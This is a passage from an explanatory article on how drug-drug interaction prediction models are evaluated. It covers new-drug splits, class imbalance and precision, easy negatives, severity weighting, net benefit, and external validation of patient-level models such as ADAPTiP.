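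The second test worked for all nine methods. It replaced one drug in an interacting pair with a drug that has no recorded interaction with the remaining one, and measured how far the prediction moved. If a model uses the links, its prediction should move more when the original pair had one. The difference, on a probability scale, was 0.17 for EmerGNN and 0.15 for the Llama model, but 0.05 or less for the other seven. TIGER, which takes in the same knowledge graph as EmerGNN, had a difference of 0.01.

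A third test, run only once, blocked the Llama model's answer from drawing directly on the listed enzymes and targets. This lowered its AUROC by about 0.2 for interactions with a link, while blocking the drug names instead did not change the AUROC for those interactions.

Developers often advertise that a model "integrates" biological knowledge. In ColdDDI, several models did use this knowledge as input, but their predictions barely depended on it. A buyer should therefore ask for a masking or swapping test as well as a list of inputs.

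### Real new drugs come in families

Liang and colleagues chose their new drugs at random, and about 5% of them had a very similar drug in the training data, the same proportion as among the training drugs. Real drugs are not developed in random order. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) plotted DrugBank drugs by chemical structure and approval date and found that drugs from the same period tend to cluster. Examples include ibuprofen and its relatives in the 1980s, blood-pressure drugs such as ramipril and benazepril in the 1990s, and hepatitis C drugs such as daclatasvir and ledipasvir in the 2010s. The first drug in such a family has no close relative in the training data whose interactions a model could copy.

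Their benchmark, DDI-Ben, imitates this with a cluster split:

1. Measure the structural similarity of every pair of drugs.
2. Link any two drugs whose similarity exceeds a chosen threshold.
3. Treat each connected group of drugs as a cluster.
4. Assign whole clusters at random to the "known" set or the "new" set.

No new drug can then be more similar to a known drug than the threshold allows, and lowering the threshold makes the test harder.

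For a series of cut-off years, the team compared eight ways of splitting drugs with the real division into earlier and later approvals. They penalised each misplaced drug by the number of years between its approval and the cut-off. The cluster split matched best for every cut-off year. This is a little surprising, because step 4 ignores dates and can easily put a 2010s family in the known set and a 1990s family in the new set. The team also had approval dates for only some of the drugs. The better argument for the cluster split is that it keeps families together, and drugs in the same family often fell on the same side of the real cut-off.

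Shen and colleagues compared ten methods, and almost all did worse under the cluster split than with randomly chosen new drugs. EmerGNN did best with random new drugs, but TextDDI and DDI-GPT, which use language models to read drug descriptions, did best under the cluster split.

Scores for some interaction types fell much more than the averages did. For interactions in which one drug slows the excretion of another, with one new drug in the pair, EmerGNN's score fell from 96.7 to 24.1 out of 100, TIGER's from 93.8 to 56.1, and DDI-GPT's from 92.4 to 72.4. Scores for the most common types fell less. For interactions in which one drug slows the metabolism of another, EmerGNN's score fell from 73.0 to 59.1 and DDI-GPT's from 69.5 to 62.3.

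One of their examples suggests why text helps. Aclidinium, an inhaled drug for chronic lung disease, and butylscopolamine, which treats abdominal cramps, have unrelated uses, but both block muscarinic receptors, and their descriptions include this fact. Given the full descriptions, which included much irrelevant detail, the classifier incorrectly predicted that one drug would weaken the other's effect on the airways. After the language model picked out the relevant sentences, the classifier correctly predicted that the drugs' receptor-blocking effects would add up.

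The text-based method TextDDI did worse than EmerGNN in ColdDDI, scoring 0.658 against 0.707 when both drugs were new. DDI-Ben and ColdDDI choose new drugs differently, and models predict the type of interaction in DDI-Ben but only whether there is one in ColdDDI. A method that handles unfamiliar drug families well may have no advantage when a similar drug is in the training data.

### Would a larger model fix it?

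*Rethinking Drug-Drug Interaction Modeling as Generalizable Relation Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a larger encoder would not stop scores from falling for new drugs. Many recent methods start from an encoder, a network that has learned from large collections of molecules to turn a structure into numbers. The researchers put three encoders of different sizes into the same interaction model. With known drugs, all three did about equally well once fully retrained. When both drugs were new and the encoders were left unchanged, larger encoders did not consistently do better than smaller ones. Retraining the encoders on interaction data did not reliably help.

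One explanation, which motivates the GenRel-DDI model, is that retraining adjusts an encoder to the training drugs and can make its representations of unseen drugs less useful. GenRel-DDI therefore uses two encoders. One stays frozen as a stable reference while the other learns from the interaction data. Another module represents each drug in relation to the drug it is paired with, so that the model learns patterns of interaction instead of memorising individual drugs.

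GenRel-DDI improves only modestly on earlier models when both drugs are new. On a benchmark of metabolic interactions, it scored an AUROC of 0.993 with known drugs, 0.892 with one new drug and 0.805 with two. The best earlier model scored 0.992 with known drugs and 0.789 with two new ones. The 0.016 improvement is about as large as the earlier model's variation between runs, and less than a tenth of that model's drop. Xu and colleagues also took the rival models' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models.

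Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern among language models. They fine-tuned 11 open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. On the 800-drug subset, when both drugs in a pair were new, every model's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.80. The largest Qwen model scored 0.750, lower than the smallest at 0.766.

Without fine-tuning, these 11 models performed at about chance, with an average AUROC of 0.51, and most gave nearly every pair the same answer. Two much more capable commercial models did far better without any training on interactions. GPT-4o reached 0.710 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.751, close to the fine-tuned open models. Of the pairs Claude flagged, 89% were recorded interactions, but it found only 27% of the interactions in the test. GPT-4o found 67%, but a third of its flags were wrong.

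So the claim that scale doesn't help holds for molecular encoders and for small language models after fine-tuning. It is weaker for general language models, because the more capable ones already had a good deal of pharmacological knowledge. Stronger models have come out since these two, so the scores of these two are best read as a minimum for what current models can do. It matters a great deal how much of that knowledge comes from reasoning and how much from memory of published interactions, because nobody has published anything about the interactions of a truly new drug. The team found that the models did no better on older drugs, which is some evidence against plain memory.

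### Most prescribing involves known drugs

A developer can fairly argue that a random pair split is closer to daily practice than a test with two new drugs, because doctors mostly prescribe drugs that have been around for years. Kpanou and colleagues partly agree. They expect their models to fail on unknown drugs, but found that the models spread information efficiently between known drugs and could help find interactions missing from a database.

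Testing on a random split of drug pairs imitates the task quite well when both drugs have long interaction records and the goal is to fill gaps in the same database. An expert can then check each suggestion before anyone acts on it.

The near-perfect scores don't apply when a doctor prescribes a recently approved drug alongside a patient's existing medicines. The relevant test is then the one with one new drug, on which the seven methods in the table scored between 0.71 and 0.83. Even the best ColdDDI scores also don't apply to some drugs already in use, because Liang and colleagues built ColdDDI without antibodies or other biological drugs, drugs containing metals (which would include lithium), or drugs with fewer than ten recorded interactions.

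Familiar drugs can also have interactions that nobody has noticed yet. A random pair split tests a model on pairs that curators have already recorded, and those may be easier to predict. The fall in scores on Jimenez and Paccanaro's later associations suggests this. Giving a known drug to an unfamiliar group of patients is a separate problem that no pair-level test can detect.

A small share of interactions involving new drugs can also account for a large share of the errors. Suppose a tool with DeepDDI's recall checks 1,000 pairs of drugs that truly interact, and in 50 of them one drug is new. At a recall of 0.964, it misses about 34 of the 950 interactions between known drugs. With one new drug its recall is 0.682, so it misses about 16 of the 50. Its overall recall is still 95%, but the 5% of interactions that involve a new drug account for nearly a third of the misses. The software can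 identify these cases by checking whether both drugs were in its training data. When one wasn't, it should report that instead of showing no alert.

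## What can a high average score hide?

Besides choosing the drugs in a test, developers decide how many harmless combinations to include and which ones. They also usually average the results over interactions that range from trivial to fatal. Each of these choices can give a weak model a high score.

### One model at four ratios

A model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.90 flags 90% of real interactions and leaves 90% of harmless combinations unflagged. On a balanced test with, for example, 1,000 of each, it flags 900 interactions and 100 harmless combinations, so 90% of its flags are right.

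Now suppose there are 20 harmless combinations for every interaction. The model still flags 900 of the 1,000 interactions, but it also flags 2,000 of the 20,000 harmless combinations. Only 900 of its 2,900 flags, or 31%, are right. With *r* harmless combinations per interaction, the general formula is:

precision = sensitivity ÷ (sensitivity + *r* × (1 − specificity))

AUROC is the same at every ratio, because it always compares one case with one non-case.

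The realistic ratio of unrecorded to recorded cases depends on what the model predicts. Judging by the drugs in the benchmark from Liang and colleagues, the ratio is about two to one for a model that predicts only whether two drugs interact. It is much higher for a model that predicts particular side effects. In the tests that Jimenez and Paccanaro built from TWOSIDES, there are about 20 unrecorded associations for each true one among familiar drug pairs, and about 33 among new pairs.

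| Interactions : harmless combinations | Flags that are right (sensitivity 0.90) | Negative predictive value (sensitivity 0.90) | Negative predictive value (sensitivity 0.50) | Negative predictive value if the model flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 90% | 90% | 64% | 50% |
| 1 : 2 | 82% | 95% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 : 20 | 31% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 95.2% |
| 1 : 33 | 21% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 97.1% |

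The fourth column shows how a model can give false reassurance. The model misses half of all interactions, though its specificity is still 0.90. If there is 1 interaction for every 20 harmless combinations, it leaves 18,500 combinations unflagged, and 18,000 of them are harmless. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 97% of unflagged combinations are safe. But 1 combination in 21 interacts to begin with, and the absence of a flag lowers that risk only to 1 in 37. With a sensitivity of 0.90, it would lower the risk to 1 in 181.

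Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, misleads in the same way. At a ratio of 1 to 20, a model that flags nothing is right 95% of the time, while the model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 is right only 90% of the time. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* makes this point about screening for rare conditions, and adds that predictive values vary between patient groups because the condition is more common in some than in others.

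### A test on side effects recorded later

In October 2026 Jimenez and Paccanaro tested their own model, DCSE, with both the usual balanced tests and a much more realistic one. DCSE learns a list of 512 numbers for each drug and each side effect, using only recorded associations. For a pair of drugs, a neural network merges their two lists into one, which the model compares with the side effect's list to produce a probability.

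They took one balanced test from Decagon, an influential 2018 model, and a variant from GMPNN, which works from chemical structure. Both tests hold out associations at random and add one negative example for each.

| Method | AUROC, Decagon test | AUPRC, Decagon test | AUROC, GMPNN test | AUPRC, GMPNN test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
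| DeepDDI | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Decagon | 0.87 | 0.83 | – | – |
| GMPNN | – | – | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DCSE | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

For the realistic test, they trained each method on the whole 2009 version of TWOSIDES. Each method then ranked the associations missing from that version, and those added by 2014 counted as true. They did not balance the test set, so random guessing scores an AUPRC of about 0.05. Another test used drug pairs that entered the database only in the later version, though both drugs had appeared in training in other pairs. Random guessing scores about 0.03 on this test.

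| Method | AUROC, known pairs | AUPRC, known pairs | AUROC, new pairs | AUPRC, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.72 | 0.122 | 0.57 | 0.043 |
| DeepWalk | 0.75 | 0.146 | 0.63 | 0.047 |
| FG-DDI | 0.64 | 0.071 | 0.55 | 0.039 |
| KnowDDI | 0.65 | 0.068 | 0.56 | 0.036 |
| SSF-DDI | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.61 | 0.044 |
| GMPNN | 0.67 | 0.073 | 0.61 | 0.046 |
| DeepDDI | 0.78 | 0.142 | 0.88 | 0.230 |
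| DCSE | 0.87 | 0.222 | 0.90 | 0.273 |

The published AUROCs of FG-DDI, KnowDDI, SSF-DDI and GMPNN were as high as 0.99. On known pairs, their AUROCs were 0.64 to 0.67 and their AUPRC was about 0.07, barely above guessing. The rarity of interactions can't explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio of interacting to non-interacting pairs.

DCSE's AUPRC fell from about 0.90 to 0.22, while its AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.87. Part of the AUPRC drop occurs because positives are rarer in this test. Random guessing gets an AUPRC of 0.50 on a balanced test but 0.05 here, so comparing 0.90 with 0.22 directly exaggerates how much worse the model became.

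DCSE's lead over the other methods is less certain than the fall in their scores. DCSE's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the code of the four methods, which were built for smaller versions of the data. Such details matter. DeepDDI scored about 0.6 on the balanced tests, where the developers trained a separate model for each side effect, and 0.78 and 0.88 on the realistic tests, where a single model covered all side effects.

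DCSE and DeepDDI did better on new pairs than on known ones because training treats every blank as a negative example. For a known pair, the model was trained to give low scores to the side effects that the 2014 version later recorded. A new pair was not in the training data, so the model had not been trained to score its side effects low.

A model with a low AUPRC can still make useful predictions at the top of its ranking. The antidepressant fluoxetine and the migraine drug naratriptan are known to raise the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity, when taken together. For this pair, DCSE placed nine symptoms of the syndrome in the top 0.12% of its scores, and seven of the nine appear in the 2014 data. This is only one example, which the researchers picked because doctors often prescribe the two drugs together. Several of the symptoms, such as nausea and dizziness,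 are also common side effects of many drugs.

Researchers disagree about whether to trust AUROC or AUPRC. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading when cases are rare. They object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation, changes with the share of true cases and ignores correctly unflagged cases. The DCSE results partly support them, since AUROC was enough to expose the four failing methods. But correctly unflagged cases matter little to a team that will read only the top of a ranked list, and precision among the first hundred suggestions would be clearer to that team than either measure.

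### How easy negatives raised the old scores

Developers of side-effect models usually make a negative example by taking a true association, such as drug A, drug B and nausea, and replacing one drug with another at random. The new combination is probably blank in TWOSIDES, but often for the uninformative reason that the new drug pair has no recorded side effect of any kind. About seven in ten possible drug pairs have none. Jimenez and Paccanaro checked the negatives generated for the four methods and found that more than 60% of the swapped pairs had no recorded side effects.

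A model can reject such a pair by learning only which drugs tend to appear together in the database, without learning anything about nausea. AUROC is an average over the negative examples, so these easy negatives raise it. Suppose that 60% of the negatives are easy and the model ranks all of them below the true cases, while its AUROC on the hard 40% is 0.65. The overall AUROC is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.86. A model that guessed at random on every hard case would still score 0.80.

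This doesn't explain the whole gap to 0.99. Random splits probably raise the score too, because a drug pair's other recorded side effects remain in the training data, and side effects tend to occur in related groups.

Developers still use the method. *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) makes two negatives from each true case by replacing each drug in turn with a randomly drawn one. At that ratio, 82% of the flags from the model in the worked example would be right. The study's new-drug test usefully keeps the new drug in both negatives, so a model can't separate true cases from negatives just by recognising which drugs are new.

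Training on harder examples does not always help. Liang and colleagues trained models on unrecorded pairs that closely resembled recorded interactions, then ran the same balanced test as before. AUROC fell by about 0.10 for four of the seven conventional methods. One possible reason is that pairs resembling known interactions are the most likely to be undiscovered interactions, so the training data contained more wrong labels. The result comes from a single run on 800 drugs.

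### Severe and rare interactions

Sensitivity counts every interaction equally. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 interactions in the worked example are life-threatening. The model misses 100 interactions, and its sensitivity would still be 0.90 if those 100 included all 20 life-threatening ones.

An older result suggests that this is more than a theoretical worry. *Tri-graph Information Propagation for Polypharmacy Side Effect Prediction* (2020) lists the side effects that one of its models predicted best and worst:

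| Predicted worst | AUPRC | Drug pairs | Predicted best | AUPRC | Drug pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 0.83 | 12,062 | Fracture of a neck vertebra | 0.996 | 516 |
| Difficulty breathing | 0.85 | 14,192 | Stye | 0.994 | 546 |
| Low platelet count | 0.85 | 7,126 | Mumps | 0.993 | 602 |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 0.86 | 8,621 | Night cramps | 0.992 | 689 |

Mumps is a viral infection, so a drug interaction is very unlikely to cause it. The model probably scores well on mumps because a few hundred pairs with the same few drugs are easy to recognise. An average over side effects gives mumps as much weight as bleeding, so high scores on dubious labels can hide weaker results on the harms doctors fear most.

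Few evaluations assess severity directly. *Drug Interaction Vectors Neural Network* (2023) sorted side effects into three groups by how well the model predicted them and compared the groups' severity scores, which were derived from social media. Scores from a clinical panel would be better evidence, and they would let a developer report sensitivity for severe interactions separately. This is harder because databases differ on what counts as "major", so a report should name its source for severity.

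Rare side effects can also be excluded before testing. The Decagon procedure keeps only side effects with at least 500 recorded drug pairs, which removes 354 of the 1,318 side effects in TWOSIDES but less than 2% of the associations.

Interactions in DrugBank are unevenly spread across types. The ten most common of the 215 types in ColdDDI make up 74.5% of all interactions, and the 100 rarest make up 0.7%. A model that never predicted any of those 100 would lose at most 0.7 percentage points of accuracy.

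Liang and colleagues trained a Llama model to name the type of interaction between two drugs. When both drugs were new to the model, its AUROC averaged over types was 0.838, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.036 when averaged the same way. A high AUROC requires only that the model score a type higher for pairs that have that interaction than for pairs that don't. The model often did this for rare types, but it usually gave a common type an even higher score, so it almost never predicted the rare one.

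Rare types are not always harder to detect, though. When asked only whether two drugs interact, another version of the Llama model found 77% of interactions whose type had at most 100 training examples, and 68% of those whose type had more than 20,000. The 77% figure rests on just 61 test cases, but it suggests that the difficulty lies more in identifying a rare interaction's type than in detecting the interaction.

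Some recent work does report scores by frequency. *DDIAgents* (2026), which uses several cooperating AI agents, divides interaction types into five groups from most to least common. It was more accurate than five other methods in every group, and its lead was largest among the rare types. Jimenez and Paccanaro broke their results down by organ system instead. Across the 24 systems with at least 20 side effects, DCSE's AUROC on known pairs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Neither breakdown separates severe interactions from mild ones, since a rare type can be mild and a single organ system includes both palpitations and cardiac arrest.

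### A model with perfect recall

MKG-FENN, a conventional method, has the most misleading score in the ColdDDI benchmark. Its recall was 0.987 with two known drugs, 0.566 with one new drug, and 1.000 with two new drugs. Anyone who saw only the first and last figures would think the model handles new drugs perfectly.

In fact it flagged 99.96% of the pairs. Half of the pairs in the test were unrecorded, so half of its flags were wrong, and its AUROC was 0.563. Its F1 score hid the problem:

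F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667

This tied for the best F1 among the eight conventional methods. Liang and colleagues point out the fault and don't count the recall as a success. With 20 unrecorded pairs per interaction, the same behaviour would give a precision of 4.8% and an F1 of 0.09.

The opposite failure, missing nearly all interactions, is harder to notice in use. The team fine-tuned a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately on drug sets of different sizes, giving it only the drugs' names. When both drugs were new, it detected 94% of the interactions in the 1,900-drug set and 0.6% in the 1,200-drug set, but its accuracy was 51% and 50%, respectively. With one interacting pair for every 20 non-interacting pairs, the version that flagged almost nothing would have a negative predictive value of about 95%.

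### Weighing false alarms against missed interactions

None of these measures takes account of how bad each kind of error is. Net benefit does. Van Calster and colleagues define it as the proportion of true positives minus a weighted proportion of false positives:

net benefit = TP ÷ *n* − (FP ÷ *n*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

Here TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and *n* the number of combinations. The threshold *t* is the probability of harm at which a clinician would act. A clinician who would act at 5% accepts up to 19 false alarms to catch one real interaction, so each false alarm cancels 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19, of the benefit of a correct flag.

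With 1 interaction for every 20 non-interacting combinations, the worked example has 900 correct flags and 2,000 false alarms among 21,000 combinations. If those flags come from a 5% threshold, the net benefit is (900 − 2,000 ÷ 19) ÷ 21,000, or 0.038. This is equivalent to finding 38 interactions per 1,000 combinations with no false alarms. The maximum for any model is 48, because about 48 of every 1,000 combinations are interactions.

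The result needs to be compared with two policies that require no model, flagging every combination and flagging none. This table gives net benefit per 1,000 combinations and assumes, for simplicity, that each model flags the same combinations at both thresholds.

| Policy | Act at 5% | Act at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everything | −2.5 | 38.0 |
| Model with sensitivity 0.90 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
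| Model with sensitivity 0.50 | 18.8 | 22.8 |

At *t* = 5%, even the model that misses half of all interactions is better than flagging nothing. At 1%, which suits a harm so serious that a clinician would accept 99 false alarms to prevent one case, that model is much worse than flagging everything. If a false alarm were as bad as a missed interaction (*t* = 50%), the same flags from the better model would give −52, and switching it off would be better.

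Clinicians have to choose the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues reject the common practice of choosing the one that maximises a statistic, such as sensitivity plus specificity, because this treats the two errors as equally bad. For ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, discussions with clinicians in several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. Drug interactions would probably need an even wider range. An extra heart tracing is a small burden, so a small risk of a fatal heart rhythm could justify one, but withholding a cancer drug needs much stronger grounds.

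The formula gives "flag nothing" a value of zero, which assumes that prescribers would catch no interactions by themselves, although many already have an interaction checker. It also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, while the thousandth may do more harm than the first if people have begun to ignore alerts. It gives every interaction the same benefit, so a developer should calculate it separately for severe ones. Finally, it requires calibrated probabilities, and a model trained on balanced data will usually overstate them when interactions are rare.

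### What to report in place of one number

Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: AUROC, a plot of calibration, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for cases and non-cases. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), makes the same recommendation. For drug interactions, a report also needs details that let readers work out what the scores would be in their own setting:

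- **Counts:** true and false flags, and true and false silences, at the threshold that users will see, with the ratio of cases to non-cases in the test and the ratio expected in use.
- **Negatives:** how the developer chose them, with separate scores for pairs that have other recorded interactions and pairs that have none.
- **Simple rivals:** the results of flagging everything, flagging nothing and ranking drugs by how many interactions they already have, as well as those of the interaction checker that users have now.
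- **Severity and type:** sensitivity for each group, with the number of cases behind it. If a model catches 18 of 20 severe interactions, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%.
- **Net benefit:** a curve over the range of thresholds that clinicians agreed on before the test.
- **Errors:** what happens after a false alarm or a missed interaction and who bears the cost, which is one of seven questions that *From Algorithm to Bedside* recommends asking about any clinical AI tool.

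Reports should also include mixed results. Nguyen, Kha and colleagues (2026) state in the abstract of *MoEDDI* that their model's calibration improved on one dataset and worsened on two. An average over all three could have hidden the decline on those two.

Hashir, Asfand E Yar and colleagues (2026), in *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction*, reviewed 238 studies from 2022 to 2025 and rated the risk of bias as mostly moderate. They often could not tell how a study had split its data or sampled its negatives. They worked partly from condensed summaries, so some of those details may be in the full papers. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether an AUROC of 0.99 comes from hard cases or from pairs that were easy to reject.

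## Does a model work for patients with a different disease?

A pair-level model makes the same prediction for ramipril and spironolactone whether the patient is a 50-year-old with high blood pressure or an 80-year-old whose kidneys are failing. A patient-level model can distinguish between these patients if its training data included people like both of them. Most patient-level models are trained on one hospital's records, and they may do worse in another clinic or for people with another diagnosis. External validation checks for this by testing the finished model on patients from another place or period, or with another diagnosis.

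### Why the same two drugs carry different risks

A model trained on younger, healthier patients has few examples from which to learn how kidney or liver disease changes a drug interaction. Digoxin, a heart drug that becomes toxic at little more than its effective dose, leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, slows its removal, so prescribers usually lower the digoxin dose when they add amiodarone. The same reduction that may be enough for a 60-year-old with healthy kidneys can leave the level too high in an 85-year-old with kidney disease, who was already clearing digoxin slowly. Liver disease causes the same problem with drugs that the liver breaks down.

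A model can misjudge risk for patients with a different disease because their background risk differs. Ibuprofen and the antidepressant sertraline each make stomach bleeding more likely. Suppose that together they quadruple the risk for everyone. If 1 in 1,000 people without a past ulcer would bleed while taking neither drug, 4 in 1,000 will bleed while taking both. If the rate for people with a past ulcer is 10 in 1,000 without the drugs, it rises to 40 in 1,000 with both. A model trained only on people without past ulcers would predict a 0.4% risk for someone with a past ulcer, whose real risk is 4%.

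Background risk affects precision, as it does for pair-level models. Cappello and colleagues cite a review of models built on health records that found a pooled sensitivity of about 0.71 and a specificity of about 0.79. With those values, 8% of flags would be correct among patients in Kim and colleagues' study who took four or fewer medicines, and 33% among those who took ten or more.

A model may misjudge a drug interaction in patients with a different disease because they take different drugs alongside the interacting pair. Ramipril and spironolactone both make the kidneys retain potassium, and too much potassium can stop the heart. Heart failure patients often take the pair with furosemide, a diuretic that removes potassium. Kidney-transplant patients often take tacrolimus to prevent rejection and trimethoprim to prevent infection, and both raise potassium further. A model trained on heart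 failure patients may learn that ramipril and spironolactone are fairly safe together, partly because of the furosemide, and then underestimate the danger for transplant patients.

The same two drugs can interact differently in patients with different diseases. Inflammation suppresses CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug simvastatin. Tocilizumab, an antibody for rheumatoid arthritis, reduces the inflammation, so the enzyme recovers and the simvastatin level falls. In someone without inflammation, the enzyme is not suppressed, so tocilizumab should have little effect on the simvastatin level.

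Genes can similarly change the effect of an interaction. Codeine relieves pain mainly after the enzyme CYP2D6 turns it into morphine, and the antidepressant paroxetine blocks that enzyme. People who inherited an inactive version have no working enzyme for paroxetine to block. Inactive versions are more common in some populations than in others, so the average effect of taking the two drugs together can differ between countries. A genetic test alone may not show how well the enzyme is working, because other medicines can change its activity. Marshall (2026), in *Phenoconversion in pharmacogenomics*, tells pharmacists to consider organ function, dose and interacting medicines alongside the test result.

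A model can adjust for kidney function, past ulcers and other medicines if its inputs include them and they vary enough among its training patients. But it cannot learn how tocilizumab affects simvastatin if none of those patients had inflammation, no matter how many there were.

Even when nothing about the drugs changes, AUROC can fall because the new patients are more alike. In Kim and colleagues' published counts, sorting the 7,505 patients into three bands by number of medicines alone (up to four, five to nine, ten or more) gives an AUROC of 0.65. Their best model, which used 14 inputs, reached 0.705 on its test set. In a clinic where everyone takes ten or more medicines, all patients would fall into the same band, so the bands would give an AUROC of 0.5. The full model's AUROC would probably fall considerably there too.

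### Records differ as well as patients

Clinics also differ in how often they test patients. A heart failure clinic may check potassium every few weeks, while a family doctor checks it once a year in someone with high blood pressure. The heart failure clinic's records will contain more cases of high potassium even if the true rates are equal. A model trained on either set of records will reflect how often patients were tested as well as their actual risk.

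The definition of harm can matter even more. Kim and colleagues searched diagnostic codes, emergency visits, hospital admissions and doctors' notes for adverse drug events, and found them in 4.9% of patients within 90 days. *Adverse drug reactions and events in an Ageing PopulaTion risk Prediction (ADAPTiP)* (Frydenlund, Cosgrave and colleagues, 2025) used data on 605 Irish general-practice patients. Researchers had interviewed these patients and read their records for the previous six months, and found that 74% had had an adverse drug event.

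The Korean patients took about six medicines on average, and the Irish patients took drugs from about six classes. The Irish patients were a few years older and their study covered twice as long a period, but neither difference comes close to explaining a fifteenfold gap. Most of the gap probably comes from what counted as an event, because the Irish events were mainly mild and few led to a hospital stay. A model moved from one group to the other would be predicting a different outcome, even though both studies use the same name for it.

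### How often anyone checks

Few studies test their models on independent data from another hospital, registry or region. *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Safety Across the Lifecycle and Decision Type* (2026) reviewed 115 studies published between 2016 and 2025 and counted 16 that did, but it cites only 13, so the share is between 11% and 14%. Only two studies put a model into a live clinical workflow.

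*Systematic review of AI-based models in pharmacoepidemiology for adverse drug event prediction* (Karampatea, Kassandros and colleagues, 2026), a narrower review of models built on health records or insurance claims, found similar results. Among the 15 studies it found, those that reported an AUROC had values from about 0.76 to 0.86. Three studies validated across datasets or databases, and one ran prospectively.

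The figure of three is uncertain. It includes work by Bagattini and colleagues (2019), who tried a method on 15 separate datasets, probably by training a new model on each. That would show that the method works in several settings, but not that a model trained in one setting works in another. The count also leaves out a study by Lu and colleagues (2023) of thyroid damage from amiodarone, although its title mentions external validation. None of the 15 studies, as Karampatea and colleagues describe them, trained a model on patients with one disease and tested it on patients with another.

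A 2026 meta-analysis by Cappello and colleagues pooled 30 models for adverse drug reactions from nine studies and obtained an AUROC of 0.841 (95% confidence interval 0.789 to 0.883). This result is of limited use here because the meta-analysis excluded studies of drug interactions, and most of the models predict a drug's side effects from its structure and biological targets, without patient data. The results also varied widely, and about 91% of the variation between studies reflects real differences in performance rather than chance. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range of 0.61 to 0.94 for the AUROC of a new, similar study.

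Cappello and colleagues rated the risk of bias as low in four of the 11 studies they reviewed, moderate in six and high in one. They consider the certainty of the pooled result low and want external validation to become a condition of publication.

The performance of hospital models that predict the same harm varies just as much. *Towards a prescribing monitoring system for medication safety evaluation* reports AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.83 for five models of QT prolongation and from 0.74 to 0.92 for 12 models of acute kidney injury. One hospital's score is therefore a poor guide to what another should expect. These ranges don't show how a single model's performance changes in a new setting, because each team had its own patients, inputs and definitions.

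Paola (2026), in *AI needs patient-level data to be 'clinically useful'*, describes a scoping review of interaction models that reached a similar conclusion. The review found "substantial" development of methods but only an "early stage" of readiness for estimating the risk of harm in real patients.

Outsiders often cannot run the missing tests because few studies share working code. Researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute and MIT examined about 4,000 published clinical prediction studies and found that 12% shared their code, and that the shared code rarely reproduced the results (OncLive, *AI-Assisted Scoping Review of Code Sharing in Clinical Prediction Model Research*, 2026).

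### ADAPTiP: from a hospital to general practice

Frydenlund and colleagues tested their model, ADAPTiP, in a different setting. They built it using data from people aged 65 or over who were urgently admitted to one large Irish hospital in 2016–17. The model is a logistic regression that uses nine of 20 candidate inputs: age, chronic lung disease, three drug classes and four complaints on arrival, such as bleeding or fainting. They then applied it with the same weights to patients aged 70 or over from 15 general practices.

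| | Hospital (development) | General practice (validation) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 798 | 605 |
| Patients with drug harm | 361 (45%) | 445 (74%) |
| Median age | 81 | 79 |
| Drug classes per patient (median) | 11 | 6 |
| Heavy burden of other illness | 41% | 15% |
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.75 (0.72–0.79) | 0.83 (0.80–0.87) |
| Observed harm ÷ predicted harm | 1.00 | 1.08 |

The AUROC rose in the new setting, which is unusual, but the inputs had a different meaning there. In the hospital, a complaint was the main reason for admission, and harmed patients had, on average, fewer than one of the four complaints. In general practice they had almost two, so the complaints there were probably symptoms that patients had mentioned over several months.

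Some of those symptoms may have been the harm the model was meant to predict. Frydenlund and colleagues note that 86% of the general-practice patients on aspirin and warfarin reported bruising, bleeding and abdominal pain. If a patient's bleeding counts both as an input and as evidence of an adverse event, the model will score well without predicting anything. The same doubt applies to the hospital patients, because 112 of the 124 who arrived bleeding were in the harm group. Such a model could help a doctor recognise drug harm that has already happened, but it doesn't help a prescriber decide whether to add warfarin.

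ADAPTiP also does not detect the combination of low-dose aspirin and warfarin. It puts both drugs in its "antithrombotic" class, so a patient on one of them gets the same score as a patient on both.

The link between chronic lung disease and drug harm can depend on the setting. In the hospital, 9% of the harmed patients had lung disease, compared with 17% of the others, so the model lowers its risk estimate for patients who have it. The disease was probably more common in the comparison group because those patients had come in for something other than drug harm, and lung disease often puts older people in hospital. In general practice, the model still lowered its estimate for patients with lung disease, even though 13% of the harmed patients had it, compared with 9% of the rest. A gap that small could be chance.

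The model underestimated risk in general practice, where harm was 8% more common than predicted. By the supplement's other measure, the odds of harm were on average about 1.5 times the predicted odds. The supplement describes this as an overestimate of risk, but a positive value on that measure indicates an underestimate.

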